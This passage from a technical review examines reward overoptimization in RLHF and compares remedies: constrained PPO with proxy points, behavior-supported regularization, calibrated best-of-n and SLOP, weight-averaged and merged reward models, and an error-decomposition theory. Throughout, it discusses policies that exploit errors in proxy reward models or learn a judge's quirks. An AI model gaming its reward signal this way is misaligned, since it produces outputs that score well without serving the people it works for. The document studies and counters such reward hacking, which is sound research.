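μ_i ← max(0, μ_i + η(θ_i − v_i)),

where η is a step size. Take an intent threshold of 0.48, the value used in the experiments. If the policy's intent score is 0.40, the multiplier grows by 0.08η and training puts more weight on intent. If the score is 0.52, the multiplier shrinks by 0.04η. It can shrink to zero but no further, so this version, μ-PPO, stops rewarding intent above the threshold but does nothing to bring it back down. Intent may keep rising if the policy improves it as a side effect of raising METEOR.

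The equality version, ξ-PPO, requires v_i = θ_i and lets the multiplier become negative. A negative multiplier penalizes the policy for a higher intent score until the score returns to the threshold.

The team also tested two other ways to use proxy points, along with ordinary PPO.

| Method | Objective |
|---|---|
| PPO | Maximize the weighted sum of rewards, with a KL penalty |
| PPO-SAT | Minimize the weighted squared distance of each reward from its proxy point |
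| All-PPO | Maximize the weighted sum of rewards, with each one at or below its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model, with each reward at or above its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model, with each reward equal to its proxy point |

The multipliers were unstable in practice, so the team limited them to between 0 and 1 for μ-PPO and between −1 and 1 for ξ-PPO. The weight on the KL term was the number of rewards minus the sum of the multipliers. With two rewards and both multipliers near 1, that weight is close to zero, and training becomes plain reward maximization.

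With a single reward, a constraint is closely related to the ordinary KL penalty. The policy that reaches an average reward of θ with the least divergence has the form

π(y|x) ∝ π_init(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/κ),

which is also the best policy under a KL penalty of weight κ. Choosing θ thus amounts to choosing κ. In theory, constrained RLHF with one reward can't beat a KL penalty whose weight is exactly right, and any practical advantage has to come from how training gets there. With several rewards, the method has more to offer, because it also finds their relative weights.

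### Results on DailyDialog

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the highest true scores, and ξ-PPO finished slightly ahead. Moskovitz and colleagues show the comparison as curves averaged over five seeds, on an axis that runs only from 0.58 to 0.70, so the differences were modest. The baselines had a fair amount of tuning. The team chose the reward weights for PPO and PPO-SAT from ten trial runs of each method, the same number of runs that they spent on finding the proxy points.

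They also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with settings chosen for the original length, and ξ-PPO was more stable. This is probably the most useful result for a developer, since a stable method depends less on choosing the right time to stop training.

All-PPO follows most directly from the idea of a proxy point, because it maximizes the rewards up to a limit. It did worse than the other two constrained methods, although it kept both rewards below their thresholds. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute its weaker performance to unstable optimization. The objective pushes each reward up until it crosses the limit, the multiplier then pushes it back down, and this cycle can repeat. In μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, the main objective pulls the policy back towards the starting model, so it doesn't push a reward higher once that reward has reached its threshold. μ-PPO still drifted above the intent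 threshold, which the team thinks may explain its slightly lower final score.

Shifting the thresholds by 10% in either direction lowered the final score. With lower thresholds, the true score rose faster at first, because the policy met the targets early and training could then reduce the KL divergence, but the score levelled off at a lower value. With higher thresholds, the KL term had little effect on training, which pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful.

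This supports the location of the proxy points, but a 10% shift is large relative to the range of scores. For intent, it moves the threshold from 0.48 to about 0.43 or 0.53, while the plotted intent scores in the runs that located the proxy point ranged only from roughly 0.44 to 0.50. The test therefore compared the proxy point with values near or beyond the ends of that range, so it doesn't show how much a smaller error would matter.

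To avoid the ten preliminary runs, the team tried using Nelder–Mead search to find the thresholds within a single training run. With two rewards, the search keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds. It trains the policy toward each pair with ξ-PPO and measures the resulting true score. It then replaces the worst pair with a new one on the far side of the other two, or a closer one if that fails. A run achieved strong true scores in 256,000 steps, less than a fifth of the about 1.4 million steps needed for ten preliminary runs and a final one.

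Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the set of reachable threshold pairs was small, so one of the three starting pairs had a moderate chance of already being good. They also placed the starting pairs near the untrained policy's scores, because random pairs tended to be unreachable. In the run they illustrate, the search stopped at a local maximum, though other runs found the global one. The search would be much harder with five or six rewards, and they did not test more than two.

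### What it costs to find a threshold

Locating a proxy point requires true scores. A developer who had these scores throughout training could stop when they began to fall, which Moskovitz and colleagues call simple but expensive.

They acknowledge the problem and reply that unconstrained methods also need some access to the true objective. This is fair, since someone also has to choose the KL weight or stopping time for ordinary PPO. They add that a well-funded developer could occasionally freeze training and ask human evaluators.

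Each such pause would be expensive. Suppose raters compare a checkpoint's responses with a fixed set of reference responses, and the policy's win rate drops from 60% at one checkpoint to 57% at the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the developer needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43)/0.03² ≈ 4,200

ratings per checkpoint. Ten checkpoints in one run take 42,000 ratings. Nelder–Mead search saves training but still needs true scores. Each pair of thresholds could use at most an eighth of the run, so a full search would evaluate about eight pairs or more, which comes to at least 34,000 ratings.

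Raters could instead compare the two checkpoints directly. If their choices follow the logistic model used to train reward models, win rates of 60% and 57% against the same references imply that the better checkpoint beats the other about 53% of the time. Detecting that difference takes about 2,100 comparisons, a quarter of the 8,400 ratings needed to compare both checkpoints with the references.

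The developer may not need to find the peak exactly, because quality changes slowly near it. On the invented best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold gain peaks at 1.00 when d = 2 and is still 0.94 at d = 1.5 or d = 2.5. A few thousand ratings across widely spaced checkpoints might be enough to rule out the steep part of the decline.

A threshold is more useful if the developer can reuse it, for example in longer runs or with other seeds. METEOR and intent scores have fixed scales, so a threshold of 0.48 always means the same thing. Retraining a learned reward model can shift or stretch its scores, so the developer would have to find the proxy point again.

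### Limiting the policy to familiar text

*Behavior-supported policy optimization* (BSPO) limits the policy without requiring a known proxy point. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai and colleagues argue that a reward model is reliable on text like its training data, and that distance from the starting policy is a poor guide to whether a policy still writes such text. A policy can move far and still write familiar text, or move only slightly and start writing unfamiliar text.

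BSPO assesses familiarity token by token. The reward model keeps the part of the network that predicts the next token, and is trained to predict the text of the preference dataset at the same time as it learns to score responses. A token counts as supported if the model gives it a probability above 0.0001 in context.

PPO trains a second network, the value model, to estimate how much reward a partly written response will earn. BSPO leaves this estimate alone for supported tokens, but when the policy writes an unsupported token, it sets the estimate to −15, below any value the response could have. The policy learns to avoid such tokens, and the rewards for familiar responses don't change. UWO and WCO, by contrast, also lower the reward of familiar responses whenever the ensemble members disagree about them.

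Dai and colleagues checked the premise by comparing the proxy's preferences with the gold model's on responses from PPO training. In three runs, the two agreed on 72–76% of pairs whose responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58–62% of pairs with unsupported tokens. Responses with unsupported tokens became more common during training. The measure therefore identifies responses that the proxy scores less accurately, but the proxy still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the pairs with only supported tokens.

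For the main comparison, the team trained the gold model on 57,000 preference pairs and used it to relabel 30,000 examples for the proxies. With BSPO, the gold score rose throughout training at all three proxy sizes, which it did not do with most of the baselines. BSPO also kept the gold score from declining at larger KL divergences than PPO with a KL penalty did. When the team flipped 15% of the proxy's training labels, every method scored lower, but BSPO still scored highest.

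Dai and colleagues tested constrained RLHF against a learned gold model by including ξ-PPO as one of their baselines. They used a single learned reward in place of METEOR and intent. To set the threshold, they ran PPO several times, noted the proxy reward at which the gold score began to fall in each run, and chose the most conservative value. ξ-PPO then held the proxy reward near this threshold, but the gold reward kept changing and response length varied unpredictably. The researchers conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimization begins.

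Proxy points have a weakness because a point measured along one training path may not apply to another. Two policies can have the same average proxy reward but very different gold rewards if one reached it with better answers and the other by exploiting errors in the proxy reward model.

However, the experiment is not a strong test of constrained RLHF. It used only one reward, so there were no relative weights to find. Choosing the most conservative threshold probably reduced performance somewhat, as low thresholds did on DailyDialog. The team also replaced the function that bounds the multipliers, because their runs had few training steps and the original responded too slowly. The gold reward would be expected to change somewhat even after the proxy reaches its threshold, because ξ-PPO keeps reducing the divergence from the starting model.

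Dai and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model directly on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4, and had GPT-4o compare the policies' responses. The table gives each policy's percentage win rate against the starting model.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8 | 46.8 |
| WCO | 53.2 | 51.8 |
| BSPO | 57.5 | 61.5 |

The pattern matches the gold-scored results, but the judge, GPT-4o, probably shares many preferences with GPT-4, which produced the reward model's training labels, so the judge and the labels were not independent. The comparison also left out constrained PPO.

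BSPO needs no true scores to find a threshold. It does have a cutoff for q, but values from one in ten thousand to one in a million all worked. A cutoff ten times above or below that range slowed improvement. The team proved that, under idealized conditions, BSPO reaches the highest proxy reward possible for a policy that uses only supported tokens. The proof therefore offers no protection where the proxy is wrong about familiar text. Because BSPO judges one token at a time, it would probably also miss repetition. Language models give high probability to text that repeats what came just before, so the endlessly repeated airport answer in Coste and colleagues' experiment might consist almost entirely of supported tokens.

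### Calibrating best-of-n sampling

Adjusting n, the number of samples, is a natural way to limit optimization in best-of-n sampling. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses a set of responses with both proxy and true scores to calculate the best n.

Let g(u) be the average true reward of responses at quantile u of the proxy reward. Best-of-n sampling selects quantile u with density n·u^(n−1), so its expected true reward is

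G(n) = ∫ g(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the condition that HedgeTune solves:

∫ g(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + n log u is negative below the quantile e^(−1/n), which is 0.99 for n = 100, and positive above it. Increasing n slightly from 100 therefore moves probability from the bottom 99% of responses to the top 1%. This helps only if the responses that gain probability are truly better than those that lose it.

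In an invented example, the true reward equals u for the bottom 95% of responses and zero for the top 5%, whose high proxy scores are errors. Then G(n) = n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1). A single sample gives 0.45, the best of four gives 0.62, and the best of fifty gives only 0.07. The optimum is n = 4, although 3 and 5 are almost as good.

HedgeTune can also adjust soft best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(w·r), where r is the response's proxy reward. Setting w = 0 gives ordinary sampling, and a very large w gives best-of-n. HedgeTune raises w until, among the responses it would select, a higher proxy reward no longer goes with a higher true reward. Khalaf and colleagues add a third method, best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random and has one setting. If proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, it comes within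 0.007 nats of the smallest divergence possible for a given proxy reward.

The algorithm relies on a theorem that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as n increases. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose responses are worth 1 in the bottom half of the proxy ranking and between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, and 0 elsewhere. Expected true reward is 0.51 for one sample, 0.08 for the best of five, 0.70 for the best of 250 and almost zero for the best of 10,000. A root-finder could stop at the minimum instead of a maximum. The conclusion does hold if g(u) rises to a single peak and then falls. That seems a reasonable assumption for many proxies, but a developer would have to check it.

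In a controlled test, the team generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and made the proxy reward equal to the true reward except among the top responses, where they reversed the relationship. When the reversal covered only the top 5% of responses, tuned soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n at about 50 samples or more.

Khalaf and colleagues then used Coste and colleagues' responses and gold model, with 44-million-parameter proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. When the gold score rose and then fell, tuning n or w recovered the peak. For some proxies that conflicted with the gold model throughout, the best setting was w = 0, which ignores the proxy. The dataset has 12,600 gold-scored responses for every prompt, so these results show that gold scores can identify good settings, but not how few scores would be enough. Khalaf and colleagues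 call the need for true scores a main limitation, and suggest calibrating once with an automated judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, tested calibration with a stated budget of 200 questions. Their method, the sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP), combines the scores of several models:

π(y|x) ∝ exp(Σ ω_i s_i(x, y)),

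where s_i is either a reward or the log-probability that a language model gives to the response. The system draws n responses from one of the models and selects among them according to the combined score. To set the weights ω_i, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to raise the average true reward on the calibration questions. A weight may become negative, in which case a high score counts against a response. HedgeTune for soft best-of-n is essentially the special case in which the starting model's weight stays at 1 and the reward's weight can't go below zero.

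In one experiment, LLaVA, an image-and-text model, answered multiple-choice science questions. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the proxy was an artificial reward that favoured wrong answers at a chosen rate. LLaVA's most probable answer was correct 66.1% of the time. After calibration, combining LLaVA with the proxy generally worked better than using either alone. When the proxy was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, the version limited to non-negative weights only matched LLaVA's own accuracy. The version without that limit did better by giving the proxy a negative weight.

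The other experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and four small language models in place of reward models. One model wrote up to 200 responses per problem, and the log-probabilities of all four served as scores. The table shows percentage accuracy on the 1,119 problems not used for calibration, averaged over different numbers of samples. "Best baseline" is the most accurate of several best-of-n rules that use one model's score or the plain sum of scores.

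| Model that writes the responses | One sample | Best baseline | SLOP, top-scoring response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

The best baseline already provided most of the improvement over a single sample. Calibration added another one to three points, except with Phi, the strongest model. The learned weights suggest that this is because calibration mainly identified which model was the best judge. When Gemma wrote the responses, Phi's score received a weight of 33.9 and Gemma's own score almost none.

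The budget of 200 questions can require up to 40,000 true scores, because the algorithm uses up to 200 responses to each question. In mathematics, a program can produce these scores with little effort by checking each response against the question's reference answer. For open-ended requests, people would have to judge each response, and 40,000 judgements is close to the number needed to track ten checkpoints of a PPO run.

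## Weight-averaged reward models tested against a larger control model

An ensemble of five reward models has to score every response five times during training. *WARM* (weight averaged reward models; Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' parameters, or weights, instead of their scores. The result is one reward model that is the same size as each member of the ensemble and takes no more compute to run.

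The method has three steps.

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples of the task, and give it a linear output layer, the head. Train the head first while the rest of the network stays frozen.
2. From this common start, fine-tune M reward models on the same comparisons. Vary the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout rate (dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training). Some of the models can also start from slightly earlier checkpoints of step 1.
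3. Average the parameters: φ_WARM = (φ₁ + … + φ_M)/M.

### Why the averaged model still works

Averaging the parameters of two independently trained networks usually produces a useless network. Suppose that in one network the first hidden unit detects politeness and the second detects length, and in the other these roles are swapped. The two networks may give identical scores, but in their average both units respond to a mixture of politeness and length.

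Shared pretraining largely prevents this because all the models start with the same arrangement of units, and fine-tuning changes it little. Sharing only the random starting parameters is not enough, because networks trained from scratch can still drift too far apart.

The property that WARM relies on is called linear mode connectivity. For two models with parameters φ₁ and φ₂, and any λ between 0 and 1, it requires

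Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ)Acc(φ₁) + λAcc(φ₂),

where Acc is the share of test comparisons in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. In other words, accuracy never dips below the straight line between the two models' own accuracies. This is something to check by experiment, not a theorem. Ramé and colleagues found that it held for reward models that differed in data order, learning rate or starting checkpoint. To preserve it, they gave every model the same initial head and kept the range of settings narrow.

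The models also have to differ for averaging to help. Two checkpoints from the same run were too similar to help much. Even for the more varied pairs, all accuracies were between about 75.8% and 76.5%, so merging improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

A first-order expansion shows why averaging parameters is similar to averaging scores. Let φ̄ be the average parameters and δ_i = φ_i − φ̄ the deviation of member i. If the deviations are small, the score that member i gives a response is approximately

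r(φ_i) ≈ r(φ̄) + ∇r(φ̄) · δ_i,

where ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters. Deviations from an average sum to zero, so averaging over the members removes the last term:

(1/M) Σ r(φ_i) ≈ r(φ̄).

The left side is the reward from an ensemble under mean optimization, and the right side is the reward from WARM. The expansion leaves out terms that depend on the squared deviations, so the two rewards can differ more as the members move further apart.

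### The argument about memorized labels

Weight averaging was slightly more accurate than score averaging on unfamiliar summaries, which the first-order argument doesn't explain. To investigate, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels and trained new reward models. A model can usually fit a swapped label only by memorizing it, because nothing else in the data supports that label.

The weight-averaged model agreed with fewer of the swapped labels than the ensemble, which suggests it had memorized less. It was also slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs, about equal or better on held-out pairs, and better on summaries written by other models. The team repeated the test with other pairs of reward models and found the same pattern.

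However, the effects were small. In the first pair that Ramé and colleagues show, agreement with the swapped labels stayed between about 45% and 49%. The models were about 77% accurate on held-out pairs, so a model that had memorized nothing would have agreed with only about 23% of the swapped labels. Averaging two models therefore removed only a small part of the memorization. Ramé and colleagues call weight averaging "far better" on the new summaries, but the accuracies for this pair were all between about 70.8% and 71.6%.

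Their explanation uses a simplified network with two parts. The first part picks out features of a response, and the second, the head, gives each feature a weight. In each training run, either both parts learn to use feature j, with probability p_j, or neither does. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature a weight proportional to p_j. Averaging the parameters multiplies the feature by p_j in the first part and again in the head, so its weight is proportional to p_j².

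A feature that every run finds keeps its full weight under both ensembling and weight averaging. A feature that a fifth of the runs find has a relative weight of 0.2 in an ensemble but only 0.04 in a weight-averaged model. Memorizing a wrong label depends on accidental details that tend to differ between runs, so weight averaging should suppress it more than ensembling does. For a weight-averaged network with L layers, similar assumptions would give feature j a relative weight of p_j to the power L, where p_j is the fraction of runs that find it.

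This result is compatible with the first-order argument, which applies to small differences between runs, while the result describes large ones. Suppose a feature contributes a × b to the score, where a comes from the first part and b from the head. If both are 1.05 in one run and 0.95 in another, averaging the scores gives 1.0025 and averaging the parameters gives 1. If both are 1 in one run and 0 in the other, averaging the scores gives 0.5 and averaging the parameters gives 0.25. For most features, reward models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint probably differ by small amounts, as in the first case, which would explain why the measured differences were small.

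The derivation also assumes unlimited training data, so there would be no individual labels to memorize. It therefore supports the explanation only by analogy, and the swapped-label experiment is better evidence. Squaring the weights also suppresses useful features when few runs find them. If only one reward model in five learned to detect factual errors in summaries, WARM would give those errors almost no weight.

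### One model family in every role

The main experiments used the Reddit summarization task and pairs of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. Ramé and colleagues replaced the human labels with labels from PaLM-L, a large Google language model. They gave it each pair in both orders and had it reason step by step before picking the better summary. They acknowledge that human judgements would have been ideal for evaluation, but they chose this cheaper procedure because earlier work had found that it agreed with people about as well as people agree with one another.

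Every model in the reinforcement learning experiments came from the PaLM family. The paper identifies them by Google's size labels, which here range from XXS (the smallest) to L (the largest).

| Role | Model | Source of its preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller | PaLM-L | Its general training and a prompt |
| Proxy reward models | PaLM-XXS | PaLM-L's labels |
| Policy | PaLM-XS | The proxy reward |
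| Control reward model | PaLM-XS | Not stated |
| Automated judge | PaLM-L | Its general training and a prompt |

The control reward model is a larger model that scored the results but was not used in the optimization. Ramé and colleagues say that it was pretrained separately from the proxies, but they do not say which preference labels it was trained on. It was 80.1% accurate on a test set of 92,000 pairs of summaries written by PaLM-XS models, and PaLM-L presumably labelled those pairs too. Single proxies were about 76% accurate on the same set, only about four points below the control model meant to check them.

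PaLM-L both labelled the preference data used to train the proxy reward models and judged the policy's summaries. The policy's win rate is therefore a reasonable test of how much of PaLM-L's preferences is lost between the labels and the trained policy, much like a gold reward in Gao and colleagues' setup. It can't show whether people would prefer the summaries, because any preference peculiar to PaLM-L counts as correct.

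Like Ahmed and colleagues' gold model, the control reward comes from the same family as the proxies and may share their errors. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between fine-tuning runs. If the control reward shares many of the errors that remain, it will rate WARM more favorably than independent raters would. The control reward did fall sharply during reinforcement learning, so it clearly does not share all of the proxies' errors. Its separate pretraining may have reduced the overlap.

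### Best-of-n sampling

With clean labels, Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models and ranked them by accuracy on the 92,000-pair test set. WARM with M = 6 merged the best six. The baselines were the two best individual models and an ensemble of those two, kept small to limit computation. The best of ten is a stricter baseline than the average member, which Coste and colleagues used. Ranking the models this way would be expensive with human labels, because the test set is larger than the entire comparison dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released.

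One set of experiments drew up to eight summaries from a PaLM model for each of 15,000 posts. Another drew up to 1,000 summaries from T5, an older Google model, for each of 1,000 posts. WARM chose summaries with higher control rewards than the baselines did in both sets, and merging six models worked better than merging two. PaLM-L rated WARM's choice above a randomly drawn summary up to 92.5% of the time.

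The size of the advantage depended on the labels. For the T5 summaries, the table gives the largest gain in control reward over the best individual model, estimated from the plots.

| Labels used to train the proxies | Largest gain from WARM |
|---|---|
| From the control model itself | 0.13 |
| From PaLM-L | 0.35 |
| From PaLM-L, with 25% swapped | 0.6 |

For comparison, best-of-1,000 sampling with PaLM-L's labels raised the control reward from about 3 to about 7, so most of the improvement came from simply choosing among many summaries. WARM helped least in the first row, which repeats Gao and colleagues' design, and helped more as the labels departed further from the control model's preferences. This pattern fits the argument about memorized labels, but Ramé and colleagues noticed that training on the control model's labels also changed how much the reward models differed from one another,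 which could explain part of it.

With clean labels, the chosen summaries kept improving up to n = 1,000, so the gain probably came mostly from more accurate ranking, as in Coste and colleagues' clean-label runs.

### Reinforcement learning

The team trained policies with a version of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO, using a KL penalty weight of 0.003 for clean labels and 0.01 for partly swapped ones. The policies clearly overoptimized. With a single reward model or the two-member ensemble, the control reward rose and then collapsed. With WARM, it peaked higher and collapsed later.

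WARM also gave a higher control reward at the same KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' runs, a heavier KL penalty did not increase the gold reward at a given KL divergence. The best penalty weight was lower for WARM than for a single reward model because the policy could move further before its control reward fell.

Merging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect the peak did not rise because the last four models were less accurate. A developer worried about training for too long might still prefer ten.

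It is less clear why WARM clearly outperformed an ensemble of the same two reward models, since the two methods had almost identical accuracy on clean labels. Small differences between them may grow once the policy writes summaries unlike any in the training data. Chance could also have contributed, because each curve appears to come from a single run. The team did not compare WARM with an ensemble of four or five members, the size that Coste and colleagues recommend, or with one that penalizes disagreement.

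WARM reduced the harm from wrong labels but did not eliminate it. At a KL penalty weight of 0.01, the best policies reached a control reward of roughly 10 with clean labels and roughly 7 with a quarter of the labels swapped. WARM also handles random swaps better than other kinds of labelling error. If labellers consistently make the same mistake, every run is likely to learn it.

In the paper's best-known result, with PaLM-L as the judge, a policy trained for 3,500 steps against six-model WARM has a 79.4% win rate over one trained for 3,000 steps against the best individual reward model. Ramé and colleagues do not explain why they took the baseline at 3,000 steps. If the baseline had passed its peak by then, the win rate overstates WARM's advantage.

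The same WARM policy beat the starting model in 99.8% of comparisons, which is suspiciously high. Human judges would be unlikely to favour one policy almost every time, even when the summaries differ greatly in quality. The policy had probably learned to write in a way that PaLM-L in particular reliably rates higher.

### What averaging leaves in place

Ramé and colleagues state that WARM does not remove every bias or misleading correlation in the preference data. In their example, if each reward model relies mainly on summary length, the merged model will probably do the same. A feature that every run finds has p = 1 in their simplified network, and squaring p does not reduce it.

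They also name two advantages of ordinary ensembles. An ensemble can include reward models with different architectures and pretraining, whose errors may overlap less, whereas WARM can only merge models that share both. An ensemble also reveals when its members disagree. A merged model gives a single score, so there is no minimum or variance for worst-case or uncertainty-weighted optimization to use.

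### Merging models and experts with different roles

Reward models can be trained on different comparisons before they are merged. In the conference version of their paper, Ramé and colleagues trained one reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and another on its harmlessness comparisons, then averaged their parameters. The averaged model handled both criteria. The team measured only accuracy on held-out comparisons and did not train a policy against the averaged model, so the experiment doesn't show how well that model would resist overoptimization.

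*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026; first released in December 2025) instead creates the variation inside one reward model, by temporarily turning it into a mixture of experts. Each block of an ordinary language model passes every token through a feed-forward layer. A mixture of experts has several versions of this layer, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only some of them.

Fu and Xue start with a fine-tuned language model and make eight copies of its feed-forward layers. One copy, the shared expert, processes every token and supplies 75% of the layer's output. The router chooses two, four or six of the other seven to supply the rest. After training on human comparisons, they merge all eight experts into one ordinary layer:

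Θ_merged = 0.75 Θ₀ + Σ g_e Θ_e,

where Θ₀ is the shared expert's parameters, Θ_e is those of expert e, and the seven weights g_e add up to 0.25.

The weights g_e start out equal, and a short calibration on 1,000 of the training comparisons adjusts them. This step probably changes them very little, because it has at most 200 updates at a learning rate of 0.0001. With a standard optimizer such as Adam, the values that determine the weights would move by only about 0.02, which would keep the weights within a few percent of equal.

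The merged model takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary reward model but runs at the same speed. A four-member ensemble took four times as long to score a batch.

The gold model was a 13-billion-parameter reward model built on Meta's language model Llama 2. Fu and Xue trained it on the same human comparisons as the proxies, so it could share any bias the proxies learned from the annotators. In the comparison with other remedies, the proxies also shared the gold model's architecture, because they were built on TinyLlama, a small model with the same architecture as Llama 2.

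When Fu and Xue ran PPO against an ordinary TinyLlama reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With the merged reward models, it peaked higher and also declined, but finished well above the ordinary model's. Merged models trained with four or six active experts generally scored higher than WARM and four-member ensembles. However, Fu and Xue tested a weaker version of WARM than Ramé and colleagues had, merging three models with different learning rates rather than the best six of ten.

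Merging the experts did not always keep the gold score from falling. With six active experts, the gold score peaked and then fell when the team merged them, but generally kept rising when the team left them unmerged. The result also depended on the shared expert's weight. A weight of 0.75 gave the highest peak, 0.5 gave the highest final score, and at 0.1 the proxy score climbed while the gold score fell.

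GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, also compared the trained policies' responses. It is more independent than the gold model because it was not trained on the same comparisons in these experiments. The table shows the percentage of each verdict it gave on the policy trained with the six-expert merged model.

| Opponent | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.4 | 34.3 | 29.3 |
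| Single reward model | 36.4 | 42.3 | 21.3 |
| Ensemble, mean | 22.0 | 60.4 | 17.6 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 28.3 | 60.2 | 11.5 |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 23.9 | 62.4 | 13.7 |

The policy won each comparison, but it led its own starting model by only seven points. The four-expert version lost to the mean ensemble, with 11.8% wins and 17.1% losses. The table has no row for WARM because Fu and Xue compared the two methods only on gold score.

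Their ordinary reward models may also have been unusually poor. In separate accuracy tests on other preference datasets, the TinyLlama version agreed with only 44.6% of the helpfulness comparisons, which is worse than guessing. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia version scored the same on helpfulness and 48.0% on harmlessness. Averaging the scores of four TinyLlama models raised helpfulness accuracy to 55.0%, whereas Ramé and colleagues gained less than a point by averaging two models. Averaging alone is unlikely to produce such a jump from models that are usually wrong. If the PPO baseline had the same weakness, part of the merged model's advantage comes from being compared with a badly trained baseline.

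## Theory: which reward errors these remedies can remove

Averaging the scores or parameters of several reward models cancels only the mistakes that differ between training runs. The benefit therefore depends on how much of a reward model's error comes from those mistakes. An experiment cannot detect the remaining mistakes if the gold model also makes them.

### Shared error and seed error

Write the score that ensemble member i gives a response as

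r_i = q + c + u_i,

where q is the response's true reward, c is the shared error, which is the same for every member, and u_i is the seed error, which differs between members. Afrin and Shihab use this decomposition to analyse ensembles of reward models and automated judges. A shared error could come from raters who favour long answers, or from a gap in what the pretrained model knows. A seed error could come from the order of the training examples.

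Suppose that all these errors average zero and are independent of one another. Let σ² be the variance of one member's total error and ρ the fraction of it that is shared, which is also the correlation between any two members' errors. Averaging k members leaves c as it was and divides the variance of the seed error by k, so the mean score has an error variance of

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k.

The variance penalty in uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) depends on how far each score lies from the mean, and

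r_i − R_mean = u_i − (u₁ + … + u_k)/k.

Both q and c cancel, so the penalty depends only on seed error. Its expected size, before multiplying by λ, is (1 − ρ)σ²(k − 1)/k. The table gives both quantities for five members with σ = 1, along with the number of fully independent members that would be equally accurate.

| Correlation ρ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Equivalent independent members |
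|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |

In each row, the error variance and the disagreement add up to σ². So for a given total error, an ensemble whose members agree closely is less accurate than one whose members disagree. A disagreement penalty can still help if total error varies between responses and seed errors are largest on the responses least like the training data.

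Adding members soon brings little benefit. At ρ = 0.5, even a very large ensemble reduces error no more than two independent reward models would. This fits the diminishing returns that Coste and colleagues found, although the formula predicts that the gains shrink gradually, while theirs dropped sharply after the fourth member.

Best-of-n sampling makes the remaining error more important, because it tends to select responses with large positive errors. If the mean's error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Afrin and Shihab show that the selected response's score exceeds its true reward by at most √(2v log n) on average. For n = 12,500 and σ = 1, this upper limit is 4.3 with a single reward model. Averaging five models lowers it to 1.9 at ρ = 0, but only to 3.4 at ρ = 0.5 and 4.0 at ρ = 0.8.

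Disagreement between members can also be harmless. For example, one member may score every response to a particular prompt a point higher than the others do. This offset doesn't change which response has the highest mean score, but it raises the measured disagreement, and putting all members on a common scale across the whole dataset doesn't remove it. UWO may therefore penalize responses partly for differences that would never have misled the policy.

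### A response that every member overrates

In the earlier invented examples comparing the ensemble rules, one member's score was always far from the other four. Now suppose the five members score a response D at 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.0, although its true reward is 0.5. Suppose also that response A, which they scored close to 2.0, has a true reward of 2.0.

| Response | True reward | Mean | Minimum | UWO reward (λ = 0.5) |
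|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.998 |
| D | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.998 |

All three rules score D one point higher than A. The two responses have the same variance, so no value of λ reverses the order, and neither would adding more members that share the error. A weight-averaged model would also score D at about 3.0, since averaging parameters approximates averaging scores when the members are similar.

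A better rule for combining the scores can't remove the shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that if you add any amount to a response's true reward and subtract the same amount from the shared error, every member's score stays the same. For example, five scores near 3.0 fit a true reward of 3.0 with no shared error and a true reward of 0.5 with a shared error of 2.5 equally well. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as human ratings or a factual check, or an extra assumption about the errors.

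Limits on optimization, by contrast, restrict how far the policy moves towards D, whatever the source of the error. If a policy writes only A and D, and writes D a fraction s of the time, its average proxy reward is 2 + s and its average true reward is 2 − 1.5s. Holding the proxy reward at 2.1 limits the loss of true reward to 0.15, compared with 1.5 if the policy always writes D. But finding the best threshold, which is 2.0 here, requires true scores.

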